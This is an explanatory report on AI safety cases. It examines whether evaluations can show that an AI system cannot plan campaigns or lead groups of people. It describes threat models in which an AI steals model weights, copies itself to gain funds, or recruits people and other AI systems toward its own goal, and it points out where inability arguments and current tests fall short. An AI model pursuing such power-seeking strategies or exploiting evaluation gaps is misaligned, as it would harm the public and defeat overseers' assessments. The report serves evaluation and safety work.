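# Testing whether AI systems can plan campaigns and lead groups of people

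## What an inability argument claims and what a leader adds

Developers of AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as writing code that breaks into computers or knowing laboratory protocols. A model that does badly on these tests may be too weak to do serious harm, and its developer can cite that weakness as a reason to release it. But a large harmful project can also need someone to choose a plan, divide the work and hold the group together until it finishes. An AI system might do that job for people who have the technical skills but no leader, or it might organize people and other AI systems toward a goal of its own. AI safety research and the study of human teams are both relevant to whether a system can do this and how to test for it.

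A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and notes that the safety policies of leading AI developers now include it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the supporting evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The scope is easy to overlook, but a case made for a chatbot does not cover the same model once it has a web browser, a long-term memory and a hundred copies of itself to direct.

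An *inability argument* is the part of a safety case which claims that a model could not cause the harm in question even if it, or its user, tried. The claim has to hold with every restriction removed, for instance on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues list inability as one of four families of argument, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service vouches for the diamond (deference). They rate inability arguments strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In March 2024 they described the systems of the time as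 "utterly incapable" of causing such harm. Two years later, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, started from the premise that AI systems could already cause significant harm.

### The argument step by step

The argument begins with an unacceptable outcome. "The model will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it into concrete events, such as the system stealing the weights of a more powerful model (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever has them run it). A red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, then lists strategies that users or the system itself could use to cause each event.

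Letting a model try these strategies for real would be unsafe, so the red team designs proxy tasks. A *proxy task* is a safe test where failure means the model could not carry out the dangerous strategy the task stands for. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, builds the same chain for cyberattacks, from risk models to proxy tasks, then to test settings and results.

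A single failure on a proxy task proves little, because the model may have an ability that the first prompt did not bring out. *Elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance on a test. It can involve better prompts, further training, or *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working routine. Clymer and colleagues ask for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. Members of the red team might do the proxy task themselves, record how they did it, and train the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, the developer has much stronger evidence that it cannot do the task. Even then, the model might succeed by a route that the recordings do not show. This is a real concern for planning tasks, because many different plans can work.

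Two more claims complete the argument. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from its users or someone modifies it. The red team must also be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, and with the AI system itself, at thinking of strategies. Since a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task, Clymer and colleagues also want a *margin of safety* between what a model can do now and the level at which the capability would be dangerous.

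The logic is simple enough to write down. For each strategy *s* on its list, the red team needs a proxy task *p(s)* for which the following holds:

if a system can carry out *s*, then it can do *p(s)*.

If a strategy *s* requires the proxy task *p(s)*, a model that fails at *p(s)* cannot carry out *s*. A model that succeeds may still be unable to carry out *s*, since the task may be only a small part of the strategy. To conclude that the model cannot cause the outcome, the developer must show that it cannot carry out any strategy on the list, and that the list omits no workable strategy that an attacker or the model would find. Even with a flawless test, the argument fails if a strategy does not require its proxy task or the list is missing a strategy.

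Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a claim about what a strategy requires can be wrong. The company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in. It then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked one or the other. The outside reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth, in which a single change went through a privileged channel while ordinary controls failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, causing a loss of more than $460 million.

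The same accidents limit what a leadership test can show, since nobody planned a campaign or led a group to cause them. A model that fails a sound leadership test cannot carry out strategies that require it to lead, but it may still carry out others.

### What the example proxy tasks test

Clymer and colleagues give three example chains from outcome to proxy task, as illustrations and without claiming to cover every threat.

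| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Example proxy task | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use the system to develop a bioweapon | A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions | Score above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development | Knowledge |
| The system acquires destructive power on its own | It survives and copies itself on the internet at a profit until it has significant funds | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using a browser | A technical step |
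| The system steals the weights of more powerful models | It gains unauthorized access to the laboratory's servers through the network | Identify weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information | A technical step |

All three tasks test knowledge or a technical step. In the second row, the strategy amounts to running a business, which involves earning income, dealing with setbacks and perhaps hiring people, while the proxy task is to open an account. If the system cannot open the account, it is reasonable to conclude that it is unlikely to run the business. Once it can, the developer has to find a harder part of the strategy that the system still cannot do, and much of what remains is planning and management.

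The first row has a different weakness. Its strategy treats the model as a reference book, which a quiz can test fairly well. But a group that already has its specialists may instead want help putting the work in a sensible order or settling who does what, and a model that fails the quiz could still give that help.

The paper mentions planning in two sentences about the red team's list. Clymer and colleagues write that an AI system might devise harmful strategies the red team has not considered, and that developers could argue this is unlikely by evaluating the system's planning capabilities. They do not describe such an evaluation. In this unusual use of a planning test, a low score would support the safety case's claim that the list includes the strategies the model could devise. It would not show that the list includes those human attackers could devise. *Understanding as an Explicit and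 Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the DeepMind case to rely more on control measures, raises the related concern that an AI system may use strategies with no human counterpart, in which case a comparison with human ability would understate the risk.

### Planning and coordination as capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had included planning among nine dangerous capabilities a year before Clymer and colleagues wrote. The group that wrote it included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its list includes cyber-offense, deception and weapons acquisition, and two other capabilities that bear directly on leadership. *Political strategy* is the ability to do the "social modelling and planning" needed to gain and exercise political influence, both on a small scale and in scenarios with many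 actors and a rich social context. *Long-horizon planning* is the ability to make plans with many steps that unfold over a long time or depend on one another, within and across many fields. The model must also adapt its plans sensibly to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, even in novel settings, without relying heavily on trial and error.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing political strategy by whether a model scores highly in forecasting competitions on questions about global affairs or political negotiations. These questions have clear answers, but a forecaster may correctly predict which side will give way in a negotiation without knowing how to make it give way. Their list includes no suggested test for long-horizon planning. None of its nine entries describes how to divide work among people, pool what they know or check what they have done, although the entry on persuasion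 covers part of keeping them committed. Shevlane and colleagues add that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks. By the same reasoning, a model could do the planning for people who have the other capabilities needed.

*Strategic planning* means choosing a sequence of actions toward a distant goal, amid several actors and obstacles, and revising it as events unfold. It includes long-horizon planning and the social modelling used in political strategy. *Organizational coordination* means dividing work among people, passing information between them, checking progress and keeping them committed to one goal. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable way to tell them apart. An agent (an AI system that acts in steps, usually with tools) has a planning problem when it has to order its own steps. Coordination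 problems arise mainly when several actors share the work and none is responsible for the whole process.

Barres and colleagues also separate the technical difficulty of a task from its organizational difficulty, and argue that the two can vary independently. Giving a patient a routine dose of medicine is easy, but the nurse has to wait for a physician to order it and a pharmacist to check it. The number of people involved matters less than how their jobs depend on one another. In *pooled* interdependence, a term Barres and colleagues take from the organization theorist James Thompson, people work separately toward a common result. In *sequential* interdependence, one person's output is the next person's input, so someone has to manage the hand-offs. *Reciprocal* interdependence is the most demanding form, because everyone has to keep adjusting to everyone else as they work.

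### The five functions of a leader

Research on teams often describes leadership by the work it does for the group. *A leadership model supporting maturation of high-performance translational teams* (Brasier, Casey and colleagues, 2023) defines this "functional leadership" as satisfying a team's needs to make it more effective. *The Power of Peer Leaders*, a study of leadership among colleagues, describes the leader's main responsibility as handling any group needs that aren't being managed. This approach suits tests of AI systems, which hold no rank and may have no formal authority but can still do the work of leading.

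That work falls into five functions. Suppose that forty volunteers want to plant 300 saplings in a public park on one Saturday in November.

1. **Choosing a plan.** The leader decides whether a few people should dig the holes on Friday or everyone should dig on the day, and prepares a second date in case of frost. When the nursery delivers only 200 saplings, she changes the layout so that the park has no bare corner.
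2. **Assigning roles.** She decides who drives the van, who keeps the first-aid box and who shows newcomers what to do. The one volunteer with experience of planting trees should not spend the morning making tea.
3. **Pooling information.** One volunteer knows that a water pipe runs under the north lawn, another that the football club needs the car park until eleven. Neither thinks to mention it until the leader asks. Psychologists build the same situation into a *hidden profile task*, a group puzzle whose clues are spread among the members, so that they can solve it only by pooling what each one knows.
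4. **Checking and correcting work.** At ten o'clock she walks along the rows, finds that one team is planting too deep, shows them the right depth and has them redo the row.
5. **Keeping people committed.** It rains at noon and a third of the volunteers want to go home. She moves the tired ones to lighter jobs, tells everyone how many trees are left and gives them a reason to stay.

Choosing a plan is strategic planning, and the other four functions make up organizational coordination. This list of five is a simplification. *Leadership in teams*, a research review by Morgeson, DeRue and Karam, describes fifteen. But the shorter list matches what is known about how groups go wrong. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) traces failures to members who do not want to act in the organization's interests and members who lack the information to do so. Keeping people committed addresses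 the first problem, and pooling information addresses the second. The scheme of Barres and colleagues covers less of the list because it takes the division of work as given. It describes the conditions an AI system meets inside an existing organization and leaves out most of the work of setting one up.

Brasier and colleagues reviewed research relevant to scientific and medical teams, and they link all five kinds of behaviour to better team performance or stronger commitment. For example, groups do better when the leader sets challenging goals for how the work will proceed, who will do it and when. But much of this evidence is correlational, and a talented team can make an ordinary leader look good.

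A tester therefore has to separate leading from doing. On the planting day, a leader who digs well may raise the number of trees planted just by digging. The *leader effect* is how much the choice of leader changes a group's results, after accounting for the task skills of the leader and the members. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, estimated the causal impact of human leaders by repeatedly assigning them at random to groups of people and measuring how the groups performed. They also had human leaders solve problems with groups of AI agents. A *follower* is therefore any group member who acts on a leader's direction, whether a person or an AI agent standing in for one.

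An exercise of this kind becomes a proxy task once a developer uses it in a safety case. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict what happens in real decisions, especially where people and AI systems interact. Most of a leader's work is interaction, so a developer who relies on an AI system's failure in a leadership exercise has to justify with particular care the inference that the system would also fail to lead a real group.

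## Checking what current evaluations cover

A developer who claims that a model cannot lead has to cite a test that the model failed. Before weighing the result, a reviewer should check whether the test involved any leading. To do this, the reviewer needs only a description of the test and a list of the five functions of a leader: choosing a plan, assigning roles, pooling information, checking work and keeping people committed.

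For each function, the reviewer asks whether a model could get full marks without performing it. If so, the test does not measure that function, and a low score is not evidence that the model can't perform it. A test measures a function directly if the model has to perform it for a group and the score depends on how well it does so. Other tests measure a function in part, and may require a weaker version of it, such as planning only the model's own steps, or combine it with other skills in a single score.

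For example, in one task from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models, the model receives a program that tries out trading strategies and has to make it run about 30 times faster without breaking any of its features. The job takes a skilled professional about eight hours. The model must decide what to try first and make sure that its changes work, so the task partly measures planning and checking. It does not measure the other three functions, because the model works alone and has no colleagues to assign roles to, get information from, or keep motivated.

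### Software tasks for a single agent

That task belongs to a suite that METR built to estimate how long a job an AI agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, and the remaining 66 are single steps that take seconds. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. AI agents tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

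METR fits the following curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent has a one-half probability of success when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its *50% time horizon*. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, so that figure soon went out of date.

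The formula accounts only for a task's length, so eight hours of programming alone and eight hours of directing six programmers would count as equally hard. The 2025 suite contains only solitary work. Kwa and colleagues write, "No tasks require cooperating or competing with humans or other agents." Five tasks come closest to involving an opponent, since they require code that can withstand an adversary. A long time horizon therefore shows that an agent can keep its own work on track for a long time, which is part of strategic planning, but it is little evidence of how the agent would plan around other people.

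Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that are common in real work but often missing from their tasks, including novelty, scarce resources, a changing environment and the need to coordinate several streams of work in real time. They gave each of their longer tasks one point for every factor present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of similar length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

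The score adds up all 16 factors, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from coordination or any other single factor. No task requires the agent to cooperate with anyone, so the coordination factor can at most describe streams of work that one agent handles by itself. Messiness also did not slow progress on tasks of under an hour, where success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

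A low score is also weak evidence of poor planning. METR staff read the records of 32 failed attempts by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and sorted them by cause. They attributed only six to poor planning or a poor choice of tools, seven to errors in reasoning or mental arithmetic, and 16 to the model abandoning the task too early. A model could fail most of the suite because it reasons badly about code and still produce a sensible plan for people who write the code themselves.

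The 97 HCAST tasks come from a larger collection of similar tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the public portion of HCAST, puts the full set at 189 tasks in 78 families, covering machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. Each task has a scoring algorithm. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but it favours work that produces something checkable, such as a file or a number, over work that produces a well-functioning group.

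### Hacking exercises

The proxy tasks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* have a similar limit. The template's worked example concerns a person without technical training who wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model could not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The proxy tasks are two sets of *capture-the-flag* challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Scoring is simple because the player either has the flag or does not. Test designers can usually convert even long exercises on simulated networks (cyber ranges) into this format.

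These challenges partly measure planning, since the longer ones require several steps in the right order. They also give some evidence of how well an agent checks work, because a person who can find a flaw in a stranger's code can probably find one in a colleague's. They don't test roles, pooled information or commitment when one agent plays alone. A longer exercise would test these only if it also gave the agent someone to lead.

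The template starts with simple attacks because, its makers argue, a model that cannot help with the easiest ones is unlikely to be a concern for harder ones. This is sensible when the harder attack needs more of the same skill, but less convincing for leadership. Experienced hackers might want a model only to divide up the targets, and a test built around a novice's needs would miss that kind of help.

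*Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that scores on separate sets of tasks may not accurately show what a model can do overall, because abilities interact. It also describes an evaluation that comes closer to testing leadership, the *human uplift* experiment, in which people attempt the tasks while talking to the model. This experiment already has human participants and a way to score them. To test leadership, researchers would have to put the participants in a group, let the model direct it, and compare the group's results with those of similar groups under other leaders.

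### Public question sets

Developers also report scores on public benchmarks, which are mostly large sets of questions with known answers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many of these questions relate to the capabilities that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI names as possible sources of risk. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies used, chose five of them, and added a newer one, *Humanity's Last Exam*, for a total of 194,955 questions. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, which they considered less relevant to safety.

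There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used an AI model as a judge. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then compared three models with the experts and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research. Nor were there any questions on two *propensities* (the Code's word for behavioural tendencies), colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategizing had 851 questions, about 0.4% of the total. Prandi and colleagues also give a figure of 3.04%, which is the average of the six benchmarks' separate shares and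 so keeps the largest benchmark from dominating the result. Nearly all of that average comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Just under 9% of the questions in each fell into this category, compared with fewer than 1% in each of the other four.

Even 851 may be too high a count. The study describes the capability as "complex multi-step reasoning and strategic thinking", and a logic puzzle can meet the first half of that description without involving a goal, an opponent or a change of plan. The check against the experts does little to resolve this, because at the rates Gemini found, a sample of 597 questions drawn as the researchers drew theirs would contain only about six on planning, too few to show whether the judge recognizes it reliably.

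The zeros describe only six sets of questions, not everything that developers test. Prandi and colleagues note that companies also commission specialized and often confidential evaluations from organizations such as METR. Counting METR's suite would remove one of the zeros, since its seven research problems test part of what automating AI research would require. *Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that question sets neglect planning, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for it.

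### What the EU Code requires

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of *systemic risk*, roughly meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Prandi and colleagues worked with 13. The seventh capability on the Code's list is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", but planning is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

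A company that signs the Code therefore has no separate duty to test planning. It must consider planning when it identifies the risks its model might pose, write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm, and run evaluations for each risk that are at least state of the art. A planning test would be an obvious part of that work if a scenario depends on the model's ability to plan a campaign, but the company can complete the process without one if no scenario mentions that ability. Whether anyone examines leadership also depends on which scenarios the company chooses.

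Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give a more general argument for starting with scenarios. They see a capability score as an input to a risk estimate that cannot replace the estimate itself, because the harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they target and how they attack. They complain that developers tend to quantify whatever they can already measure. This habit weakens the testing of leadership, because a quiz is much cheaper to run than an exercise with a group.

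Once a company decides to test planning or leadership, the Code's requirements are fairly demanding. Evaluators must try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the relevant misusers would, and they must test it with the tools and scaffolding that people are expected to use with it. For a model intended for sale as a manager of other AI agents, that would seem to mean giving it agents to manage. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, with some exceptions, requires outside evaluators as well as internal ones. Its examples of suitable methods include simulations and human uplift studies, so a group exercise would qualify.

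The Code is voluntary. The chairs who led the drafting describe it as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act and say they wrote its *Safety & Security Chapter* for perhaps 5 to 15 companies. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter.

The Code also affects the inability claims these companies make. In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* observed that developers relied largely on inability arguments, stated or implied. The Code requires a narrower claim than a general statement that a model is too weak to do harm. For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and leave a margin for error. It can concede that a model has passed one level of hacking ability, but it must then name a higher level and explain why the model falls short of it. Google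 DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was similarly narrow, focusing on stealth and situational awareness.

Claims of this form are easier to check, and a reviewer can apply the audit to each one. Suppose a company cites capture-the-flag scores as evidence that its model cannot yet run a large cyberattack. The scores may support that claim for an attacker working alone with the model, but they don't measure most of what a leader would do in a group attack.

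### Tests with several agents

Recent benchmarks fill part of the gap by having AI agents work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four ways of organizing several, including one with a central coordinator and one in which the agents interact as equals. It measures how much extra communication each arrangement needs and how far errors spread between agents. The communication overhead was 285% of the single agent's baseline with a central coordinator and 515% in a hybrid arrangement.

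*When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026) applies the idea to industrial scheduling, where agents must finish jobs by their due dates while staying within shared limits such as an energy budget. It records how many jobs the agents complete, how late the jobs are, and how many decisions and coordination messages the agents make. These measures are closer to a manager's concerns than capturing a flag is. But the message count only measures how much the agents communicate, not how well they coordinate, since a good leader might send very few messages, and so might one who forgot to ask about something important.

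Both benchmarks mainly compare forms of organization. A test that isolates the leader effect would change only the leader and keep the form and the followers the same. The agent-team benchmarks therefore get only partial marks in the table below, even for functions that their agents perform for one another.

| Test | Choosing a plan | Assigning roles | Pooling information | Checking work | Keeping people committed |
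|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 suite | In part | No | No | In part | No |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | In part | No | No | In part | No |
| The six public question sets | In part | No | No | No | No |
| Agent-team benchmarks | In part | No | In part | In part | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. The agent-team benchmarks get a "no" for assigning roles because the researchers choose the structure, although a coordinating agent may still hand out jobs within it. The question sets include 642 items on manipulation, persuasion or deception, but these don't test commitment, because a model can answer a question about persuasion without keeping anyone at work. Solving a problem in several steps, however, does involve at least some planning.

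The claim that strategic planning is "unmeasured" is too strong. METR has measured a single agent's ability to carry out long tasks since at least 2025, and researchers also test planning with business simulations and graded plans. There are now benchmarks for coordination among AI agents as well. But none of the tests in the table measures how well a group of people performs with a model in charge, and none directly measures any of the five functions. A developer could cite a poor result on one of them as evidence of weak planning in software or hacking, but would need a different test to argue that the model could not hold a group together.

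## Deciding whether leadership needs a test of its own

A developer might argue that leadership needs no test of its own because it is just a mixture of persuasion, long independent work and general reasoning, which evaluators already test. Leadership may instead be a separate skill that a model can have or lack regardless of its other scores. It may also depend mostly on the money, authority and trust that a leader has, in which case testing the model alone would reveal little. There is some evidence for each view, and each leads to a different approach to testing.

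### Leadership as a mixture of other skills

Most of what a leader does seems to rely on abilities that can be tested separately. Choosing a plan and checking work take reasoning, seeing a project through takes the ability to work independently for a long time, and keeping people committed takes persuasion. If a model does all of these well, it is hard to say what else it would need to lead. An exercise with real groups would then cost more than the separate tests without adding to what they had shown.

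The best evidence for this view is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Four of them imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. Across 96 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting), a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in its scores on the four work-related benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similarly dominant factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but it drew on the same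 leaderboard, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

If leadership follows this pattern, a developer could estimate it from tests already run. But neither set of benchmarks includes a test of leading a group, and factor analysis cannot find a skill that none of the tests measures. The general factor also partly reflects time, since newer models are better at most things. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure the drop was real. The average score also left 23% of the variation in the work-related benchmarks unexplained. That may not matter to someone buying software, but a safety case concerns one particular model, and the average score may be a poor guide to that model's abilities.

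There are exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common among Anthropic's Claude models, in which coding is strong but vision and mathematics are weaker. Training can also improve one skill more than the others. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that researchers fine-tuned very small models to be as persuasive as very large commercial ones. A low general score would therefore be poor evidence that a model cannot persuade, because a user could train it to.

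### Persuading people and leading them

Some human leaders' groups perform better than others' even after researchers account for the leaders' individual task skills, which suggests that leadership is a separate skill. Nobody knows whether the same holds for AI models, but comparing how well they lead with how well they persuade would be a partial check. The best current models are already persuasive, so they should also lead well if leading is mostly persuading.

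*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with human experts. Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities released the results in June 2026 and have since revised them. The paper covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. They did not know which kind of persuader they had. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

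The human persuaders included 56 top competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. They also beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9.

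In the fourth experiment, canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per participant and the model about 21 pence more.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and delays of about 90 seconds, similar to the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

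Leading a group well seems to work differently. In their experiment with human leaders, Weidmann and colleagues found no link between how much a leader wrote and how well the leader did. Better leaders asked more questions, and their teams had more back-and-forth. This doesn't show that persuasive models lead badly, since a model can ask questions too, but a high persuasion score may reflect a habit that is of little use when the leader's job is to find out what other people know.

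Leadership also differs from persuasion in the commitment it requires. A campaign that lasts a year needs people who keep turning up, and a single conversation did not produce much lasting change in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later. However, a leader could keep talking to its followers, and the researchers did not test repeated conversations.

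AI systems have sometimes managed people much less well than these persuasion results might suggest. An AI agent running a San Francisco shop excused 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. But this is one anecdote, and *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites an experiment by Zohrehvand and colleagues in which an AI manager raised the performance of human teams. These results make it plausible that an AI system can be good at persuasion without being good at management, but the tasks and settings differed too much to establish this.

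### Leadership as a matter of position

People often follow a manager because the manager pays them, can dismiss them or is backed by someone who can. A mediocre boss with a payroll will usually get more done than a gifted organizer whom nobody has a reason to obey. On this view, a test that gives the model no budget or authority leaves out most of what makes leadership work.

Workers' accounts of AI systems that assign or recommend tasks fit this description. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers reported that they had to explain little when they followed the system but had to justify departing from it. One said that after the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The recommendation had the employer's authority behind it, so the system did not have to persuade anybody.

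The identity of the leader can also change how people receive the same words. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which people rated identical supportive messages as less empathetic when they were labelled as AI-written. The review also reports a field experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference between AI and human management in workers' performance, motivation or sense of fairness. If the manager's skill mattered little there, that would favour the position view. But jobs on such marketplaces are usually small and separate, so a manager has little to coordinate.

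Leading people clearly depends on more than position. The agent in the San Francisco shop had money and formal authority but still struggled to enforce punctuality. In the experiment by Zohrehvand and colleagues, the AI manager helped its team through communication alone. A capable model might also acquire a position it did not start with, since one that can raise donations can fund part of its own budget.

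A leadership test can still be useful even though a leader's position matters, but evaluators should give the model the money and authority that a real user could give it, and then vary both. If a model fails with no budget and no title, evaluators learn only that it cannot lead from that position.

### When a failed component proves inability

These three views matter for a safety case because an inability argument usually rests on the AI system failing at one part of a harmful strategy. That failure shows that the system can't carry out the strategy only if the part is necessary and nobody else can supply it.

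A restaurant owner who cannot cook can still open one by hiring a chef, so a cooking test will not show whether she can succeed. Her poor cooking will stop her only if she also cannot organize other people, which here means finding, hiring and keeping a chef.

The same reasoning applies to a model working with people or other AI systems. The group can carry out a strategy only if, for each component the strategy needs, at least one member can supply it. Before concluding that the group cannot succeed because the model fails at one component, the developer has to show that every version of the strategy needs that component and that no person or AI system the model or its user could bring in can supply it.

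In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals. They recognized that others can supply what a model lacks, but their list of dangerous capabilities has no entry for leading a group. An evaluator who worked only from that list could miss the skill that lets a model make up for its weaknesses.

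The rule also means that failing a test of one component skill does not prove that a model cannot lead, even if leadership is only a mixture of such skills. A model that fails a persuasion test might still lead people who earn a salary or already believe in the cause. One that loses track of long projects might still lead if a human assistant keeps the schedule.

If leadership is a mixture of persuasion, long independent work and reasoning, a developer whose model does well on tests of all three has to concede that the model can probably lead. Only a direct test of leadership could show that it can't.

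The same rule applies to a leadership test, because a model that cannot lead may still provide the technical step for a group that has a capable human leader.

### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented and describe no real model. Suppose that a project needs a good plan and one difficult technical step. A model working alone has a 0.8 chance of producing a sound plan and a 0.02 chance of completing the technical step. If the two are independent, its chance of success is

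0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016.

Now suppose that the model tries to recruit a specialist. It has a 0.5 chance of finding and recruiting one, the specialist has a 0.5 chance of completing the technical step, and the model has a 0.6 chance of holding the group together until the work is done. The chance of success becomes

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The chain is now longer and has two new ways to fail, but overall success is seven and a half times as likely because the chance of success at the technical step has risen from 0.02 to 0.5.

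| Factor | Alone | With a specialist | Kind of test that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sound plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | Planning tests; long solo tasks in part |
| Recruit a specialist | – | 0.5 | Persuasion experiments in part |
| Complete the technical step | 0.02 | 0.5 | Hacking or knowledge tests for the model; an estimate of the available people for the specialist |
| Hold the group together | – | 0.6 | A leadership test with followers |

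Hacking and knowledge tests measure the model's own chance at the technical step, the 0.02, which the second calculation does not use. If a developer proved that this chance was zero, that would remove the risk from the model working alone, but the 0.12 would not change. Persuasion experiments measure only part of recruitment, because the model also has to find the right person and gain their trust. No test of the model can measure how good the available specialists are. That depends on who might join the project, so it has to be estimated in a risk model.

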